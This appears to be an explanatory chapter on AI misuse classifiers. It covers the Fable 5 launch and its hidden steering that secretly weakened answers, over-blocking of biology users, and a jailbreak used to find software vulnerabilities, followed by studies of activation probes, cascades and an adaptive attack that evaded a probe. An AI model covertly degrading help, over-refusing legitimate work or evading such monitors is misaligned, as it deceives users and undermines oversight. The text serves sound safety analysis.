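The hardest term to estimate is M, the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the small probability that one answer causes it. M should count only help that the attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so two people who agree on a classifier's accuracy can disagree completely about where to set its threshold.

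### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 had further safeguards that the launch post's list of classifiers left out. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage about them from the model's 319-page system card in his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). According to that passage, Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The methods included prompt changes and steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well and without notifying the user.

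Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate within those organisations could be much higher. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic, up to 30% of their requests could have received weakened answers. If they were large customers who produced 1%, up to 3% could have.

Complaints began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported several from people who work in AI. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, was appalled that access to a tool for his work had been taken away in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, expected researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease to lose help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened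 the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He was objecting to what the rule forbids, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve his concern. Lambert's complaint about secrecy would also still apply if every flag were correct.

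Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, the company said, can be narrower, so it can ship sooner and raise few false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

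The explanation is plausible as engineering, but a false positive does more harm when it is hidden. Without a notice, a user doesn't know to rephrase the question or try another company's model, and may spend days building on a weakened answer. Hidden mistakes also produce no complaints, so the developer loses one of the main ways of finding them. Once users know that hidden safeguards exist, any poor answer about machine learning looks suspicious, including in the 99.97% of traffic that the safeguards never touched.

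### The export ban and a stricter classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. When Anthropic later tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities and all could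 write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to do harm.

If Anthropic was right, the ban was itself a very damaging false alarm. But the government had some reason to worry, because Anthropic had just told the public that the new safeguards were robust enough for general release, and outsiders had already found a way around part of them.

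The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier would block a different one. Anthropic also wrote that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The company maintains that the original technique gave nobody a dangerous ability, so in exchange for access to the model, programmers had to accept more false positives from a block on something that Anthropic considered low-risk.

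### Fewer fallbacks, counted in different ways

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had by then become a running joke, and that some users had reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests. After retraining, most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology reached Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

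Anthropic also defended the original block. It argued that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such a person can present dangerous work as ordinary research. The two are hard to tell apart because much of biology is dual-use: the same work can heal or harm. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxins in a snake's venom. Anthropic wrote that the alternative to a broad block was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

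An 85% fall in fallbacks does not mean that false positives fell by 85%. A virologist whose question goes to Opus 5 would call that a mistake, but under Anthropic's rules the classifier has worked as intended. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, describes the same improvement as safeguards firing 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower claim leaves out the professionals who were still blocked.

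The page has a similar problem with cybersecurity. Its introduction refers to 60% fewer false positives, but according to a later passage, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Allowing more requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

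These percentages also don't show how the number of missed attacks changed. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure. The 85% could reflect a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, greater tolerance of risk, or some of each. The episode does show that about two months' more work could have avoided much of the original blocking. It is impossible to tell whether the broad block prevented an attack in those two months, because that depends on what people would have done with answers they never received.

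By November, Anthropic had chosen the delay it avoided in June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei also wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not good enough for more capable models.

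A critic could take the pause as evidence that Anthropic had been releasing models faster than it could build accurate safeguards, leaving users to deal with the false positives. The company sees it as evidence that it will give up sales when the risk is too high, and both can be true. A pause also changes who is affected. In June, biologists lost most of the benefit of a new model while programmers kept it, but when there is no release, both groups have to wait.

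### What happens after a flag

The harm a false positive does depends heavily on what the provider does next. An outright refusal is the worst response for a harmless user, who gets no output and may not know why, but it also denies output to an attacker.

A fallback gives both the student and the scientist the older model's answer. For a student's question about how vaccines work, Opus 4.8 was probably almost as good as Fable 5, so the student lost very little. A scientist whose problem only the newer model could solve lost nearly as much as with a refusal. Fallback therefore helps casual users more than it helps the specialists whom safeguards flag most often. It also requires the older model to be safe enough to give to an attacker.

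Anthropic's own benchmark results give a rough idea of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and the more restricted Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with an Opus model taking over the tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, and Anthropic may mean to restrict some of the affected tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, a task counted as failed if the safeguards intervened. A business that has built software around one model could see similar failures if the software can't handle the switch to another.

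Fallback can also encourage a provider to flag more requests. Suppose a refusal costs a harmless user $20, a fallback costs $2, and a missed attack still costs $1 million. By the earlier formula, the provider should refuse requests with more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being harmful, but should send anything above 1 in 500,000 to the older model. Each false positive then costs a tenth as much, but there are more of them, so the total cost to users could fall by much less than a factor of ten. Anthropic's choices at Fable 5's launch fit this pattern, since refusing to discuss biology at all would have been much harder.

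A visible notice is easy to send and works well with either response. It lets the user work around the mistake and report it. However, an attacker can use the notices to test which wordings get through, which is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding some safeguards. Hiding the flag reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since a patient attacker can compare the quality of answers.

Under vetted access, a provider verifies a specialist's identity, then relaxes the safeguards for that person or their institution. Anthropic exempted some users from its earlier classifiers after checking by hand that their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept their systems secure. It now has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is similar, and the company acknowledges that its standard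 safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

Vetting changes p, the probability that a request is malicious. A question about a virus might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious if it comes from an anonymous account, but a 1 in 10 million chance if it comes from an established vaccine laboratory. With a threshold of one in a million, a provider would block the first request and answer the second, even though the text is identical. A classifier that reads only the text could not tell them apart. Because the exemption is valuable to thieves, Anthropic asked about information security.

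The checks take time and favour people backed by institutions. Anthropic announced its plan for biologists in June, was still promising access in August, and had enrolled only the first participants when it released Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was then open only to organisations in the United States. OpenAI's programme accepts selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A graduate student in Nairobi or an independent security researcher may be unable to prove that they have an equally good reason to ask.

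Vetting also doesn't help people whose requests aren't specialised. Someone who wants to understand a blood test, or who describes a skateboarder in African American English, has no credentials to submit and shouldn't need any. These users will face fewer false alarms only if the provider improves the classifier or moves its threshold.

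## Do internal states add anything to a separate classifier?

People who can't get vetted access will face fewer false alarms only if detectors become more accurate, and adding an internal-feature monitor to a separate classifier might help. For images, the evidence so far is discouraging. In the *InGuard* tests, a detector was slightly less accurate on half-finished pictures than the same type of network was on finished ones, so its main advantage was that it could stop generation early. For text, several teams have compared activation probes directly with separate language models.

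### Asking Gemini or reading its activations

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes, which are small detectors trained on a model's activations, with three Gemini models prompted to judge whether a request sought help with a cyberattack. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the three prompted models, so part of the experiment compares probing a model with asking the same model.

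The team trained the probes on about 3,200 labelled prompts, none of them long. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They ran every detector on nine test sets, four harmless and five made of attacks.

The ordinary short prompts were coding requests. The long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, surrounded a coding request with whole code repositories. For the long attacks, the team placed a harmful request at the start or end of such a prompt or just before its last repository. Other attacks became malicious only over several turns, used known jailbreaks, or were short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them. An automated grader checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers.

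The researchers ranked the detectors by the same weighted average of error rates that they used to set the probes' thresholds. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

The table shows three of the probes beside the three language models. The probe the team selected for further experiments takes attention-weighted averages over short windows and uses the highest average. The MultiMax version is trained the same way but uses the highest-scoring token for each head.

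| Test set | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | MultiMax version | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 6.7% | 12.8% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
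| **Missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 26.3% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 23.0% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.50% | 3.71% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

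The averaged probe missed 99% of the long attacks, while the selected probe missed 3% and Flash missed 6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 231 prompts, of which the selected probe missed 7 and Flash 14, so chance could explain the gap between those two. On rewritten attacks, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash 21%, a gap much too wide for chance to explain. On short hard negatives, the selected probe did better than Flash, wrongly flagging 7% (about 10 prompts) compared with 14% (about 21).

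Kramár and colleagues write that the MultiMax version outperforms all the language models, but in their table Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors. The totals are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the MultiMax version and 4.2% for Pro, which would put the probe ahead of Pro but still behind Flash.

The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. An appendix reports results under the team's earlier weights, which counted a missed attack as 1 instead of 5. Under these weights, two probes, including the selected one, had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probes benefited because the researchers could adjust the probes' thresholds to suit these weights. At its adjusted threshold, the selected probe wrongly flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts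 but missed 70% of the rewritten attacks.

The Gemini models also received only instructions, with no training for this task. The team tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both kinds of error. A classifier fine-tuned on thousands of examples, like Anthropic's, would probably have performed better.

### Three comparisons from 2025

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. This differs from looking for misuse, because a patient asking about chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation but isn't doing anything wrong. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside collections, including medical records and posts about mental health. Half the examples in each collection were high-stakes.

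The best probes had about the same AUC as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives affect users directly.

The probe sometimes made the same kind of mistake as a keyword filter. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Adding a few hundred examples from the datasets used for testing raised the probes' average AUC above that of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B classifier. The fine-tuned language models didn't get the same extra examples, so it is unclear which approach would have gained more.

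In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors for requests for help with biological weapons on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. They tested the detectors on about 6,500 harmful prompts, some of which human testers had used successfully against a Claude model. A probe that took the highest moving average of its token scores performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the guarded model's compute. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which needs 0.6%.

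The researchers also retrained only the guarded model's last layer as a classifier. This detector reuses the results of the earlier layers, so only one layer has to run twice. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25% of the guarded model's compute. Its error was much higher than that classifier's on data like its training set, but it did just as well on unfamiliar attacks, a result they attribute to the larger model it is built on.

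That result is good evidence that a large model's activations already contain the results of computation that a small classifier would otherwise have to do. It doesn't show that they contain anything a separate classifier can't find. Fine-tuning the whole large model as a classifier still worked slightly better than retraining one layer.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, mainly compared probes with one another. A linear probe adds up the contributions of single activations, so it can't represent a case in which two activations signal harm only when they occur together. Their polynomial probe adds terms that can:

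s = w₀ + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + Σᵣ μᵣ(vᵣ·z)³ + …

Here z is the average of the prompt's activations and the other letters are learned weights. The software computes the linear part first and stops if the result clearly indicates that the prompt is harmful or harmless. Otherwise it adds the squared terms, then the cubed ones, up to the fifth power. Stopping early often performed as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights than a linear probe.

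On WildGuardMix, a public collection with many adversarial prompts, linear probes on four open models had F1 scores between 83.2 and 88.0 out of 100. The full polynomial raised these scores by 0.04 to 1.4 points. The linear probes had scored 95 to 98 on held-out prompts from the training collection, so their drop on unfamiliar prompts was about ten times as large as the polynomial's gain.

The studies agree that probes can compete with small or medium-sized classifiers, but they seem to disagree about averaging. It was among McKenzie and colleagues' best methods, yet it failed in both the Anthropic and Google DeepMind tests. Prompt length probably explains most of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues used conversations of at most 4,000 tokens, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole text. When a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of code, averaging can hide a few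 harmful lines.

The test data are also limited evidence of how well probes would resist attackers trying to defeat them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that the people who wrote the attacks were targeting other models and had no access to the probes. A probe might do worse against attackers who target it, partly because it relies on the same model they are manipulating.

### The cost of scoring one token

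A linear probe needs two arithmetic operations for each activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, use Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as an example and count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer would need

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model uses nearly all its parameters for every token, again with about two operations each. For a small classifier with 4 billion parameters, that comes to

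2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

or about 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues list the same Gemma model with 62 layers of 5,376 activations, which would raise the probe's cost to 667,000 operations and reduce the ratio to 12,000. The difference hardly matters, because Gemma itself needs about 54 billion operations per token. The classifier adds 15% to that and the probe adds about a thousandth of one percent.

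This comparison assumes the activations require no extra computation, which is true only for someone who is already running the model. A company that wanted to probe a model it wasn't otherwise using would have to perform all 54 billion operations.

### Passing on only the suspicious cases

A probe is so cheap that a provider can run it on everything and save the separate classifier for suspicious cases. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of such a cascade as

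cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic and f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful requests out because these are too rare to affect the bill.

Anthropic's 2026 systems show how much the first stage matters. Let 1 unit be the cost of running the second-stage classifier on all traffic. In the first cascade, a smaller language model costing about a third as much screened everything and passed on about 10%:

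0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

In the final system, a probe replaced the smaller model and passed on about 5.5%:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units

The second figure is about one-eighth of the first, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the reduction comes from removing the smaller model, which used 77% of the first cascade's compute, and the rest comes from escalating fewer requests. If the probe had escalated 10% of requests, as the smaller model did, the second cascade would have used 0.10 units, a little over a fourfold reduction.

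Cunningham and colleagues also say that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than their original exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of that reduction. Moving to a newer, more efficient classifier had already cut compute to about a third, and the first cascade brought the total reduction to 5.4 times. On their collection of attacks, a probe and classifier together did better than the classifier alone while using 100 times less compute. In live traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of requests to the classifier, so the system used about 18 times less compute than running the classifier on everything.

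A cascade of this kind misses any attack that the first stage scores as harmless, because the second stage never receives it. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the classifier after it misses 5% of the attacks it receives, the cascade misses 6.9% in total.

Even so, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes got slightly better results from a cascade than from its second stage alone. They think this is because the two stages made different mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 harmless requests, and a probe in front of it would have cleared 40 of them while mistakenly clearing hardly any attacks. The cascade flags only 60 harmless requests, so the provider can lower the classifier's threshold until the cascade flags 100 again, and catch more attacks. An attacker who learns to fool the probe would undo this gain.

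Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify requests with clearly high or low scores and sent only the uncertain ones to a Gemini model. With Gemini Flash, this cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of requests Flash had to judge at the best setting, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

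McKenzie and colleagues sent a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. The model could skip 60% of the conversations with no loss in average AUC. That rule suits a test set in which half the examples are high-stakes. In live traffic, where nearly every request is harmless, the cases around the median would be harmless too, so a provider would have to escalate the cases with the highest scores instead.

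### Averaging the two scores

Once a request reaches the second stage, the provider has two scores for it and needn't discard the first. Anthropic's final system combines them like this:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Both are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, and positive values mean that harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives a disguised attack +3 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = +1.2, or a 77% probability of harm, so a threshold of zero would catch an attack that the classifier alone would miss. If a chemistry student's question gets +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the student gets an answer. Blocking whenever either score is positive would have stopped both the attack and the student's question.

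Averaging works only if the detectors make different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ²·(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

With ρ = 1 the second detector adds nothing. With ρ = 0.9 the variance falls by 5%, and with ρ = 0.5 it falls by 25%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on the same weapons exchanges they used to test their probe's design, again setting every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third the size. By itself, the probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku.

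They measured how similar the detectors were with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two detectors rank the same items:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² ÷ (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If one detector ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. The probe's correlation with the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two classifiers.

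The combinations fit this pattern. Averaging the two classifiers' scores was modestly better than either alone. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks much more, although the probe requires almost no extra computation.

These results are slightly too favourable because the researchers chose each pair's weight using the same attacks they used to measure its success. The effect is probably small, because they tuned only one number per pair, every pair had the same advantage, and equal weights worked nearly as well as the best weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

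### Different mistakes or different information

This experiment is the most direct test of whether a probe improves a good classifier at a fixed false positive rate, and the probe did improve it. But the probe may have helped because it was a different kind of detector on a larger model, rather than because activations contain something the text lacks. The two separate classifiers were both Claude models with similar training, so they would probably share mistakes. A separate classifier from another company, or one as large as Sonnet 4, might have complemented the Haiku classifier just as well, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't test one.

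*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% for probes on Llama-3.1-8B and concludes that safety-relevant information already exists in the model's activations. It does, but the model computes them from the text, so they can't contain facts about a request that are absent from the text. They can, however, make some facts much easier to extract.

The advantage should therefore be greatest for disguised requests, such as those in cipher. Kramár and colleagues cite a study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against such attacks better than language models did. The advantage should shrink as the separate classifier gets larger. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a probe improved several small and medium-sized language models, including one that performed worse than the probe alone. It didn't improve the peak performance of the strongest, Llama-3.3-70B,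 which was also the model whose activations the probe read. They leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations.

Differences in training also lead to different mistakes. Fomin compared a probe with a guard model at similar false positive rates, 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for the guard model. The probe caught 31 percentage points more of the jailbreaks and 26 points more of the indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page. But it caught only 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for the guard model, which was built to detect them. Almost any probe would look useful compared with two other text classifiers in the same tests, since one caught none of the harmful requests and the other wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

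Low correlation with a classifier isn't enough to make a detector useful. A detector that gave random scores would have no correlation with a good classifier, and combining the two would only make the classifier worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a probe on an early layer of a language model. The probe's AUC was 64 for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones but 87 for separating two harmless collections from each other, so it was detecting topics more than harm.

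A probe on a middle layer did much better, with an AUC of 93. It blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts modified by an adaptive attack. The highest score among the modified prompts was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have helped. If a system averages probe and classifier scores, as Anthropic's does, scores that low could also cancel out a correct warning from the classifier. Anthropic's final system held up much better when people attacked it directly, but they found only one high-risk vulnerability, which is too few to show how much the probe contributed.

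### What a provider needs to run a probe

A probe needs the generator's activations, so only someone who controls the model while it runs can use one. A hospital that builds an app on another company's model receives only text. It can check that text with a downloadable guard model, or run an open model on the text and train a probe on that model's activations. The second option is another separate classifier, because the hospital has to pay to run the whole open model.

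Training is inexpensive for those who do have access. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their entire project, including failed experiments, and stored their data and activations for less than $10 a month. Cunningham and colleagues' probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available data.

A developer has to refit the probe for every new model. Anthropic studied its probe on Claude Sonnet 4 but needed one that used Sonnet 4.5's activations for the final system. The developer can reuse the labelled examples but has to fit new weights, choose a threshold and measure false positives and false negatives again.

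If the new probe isn't ready at launch or turns out worse than the old one, the provider can send more traffic to the separate classifier until the probe is fixed. Based on Anthropic's figures, running the classifier on all traffic would cost about 18 times as much as the cascade.
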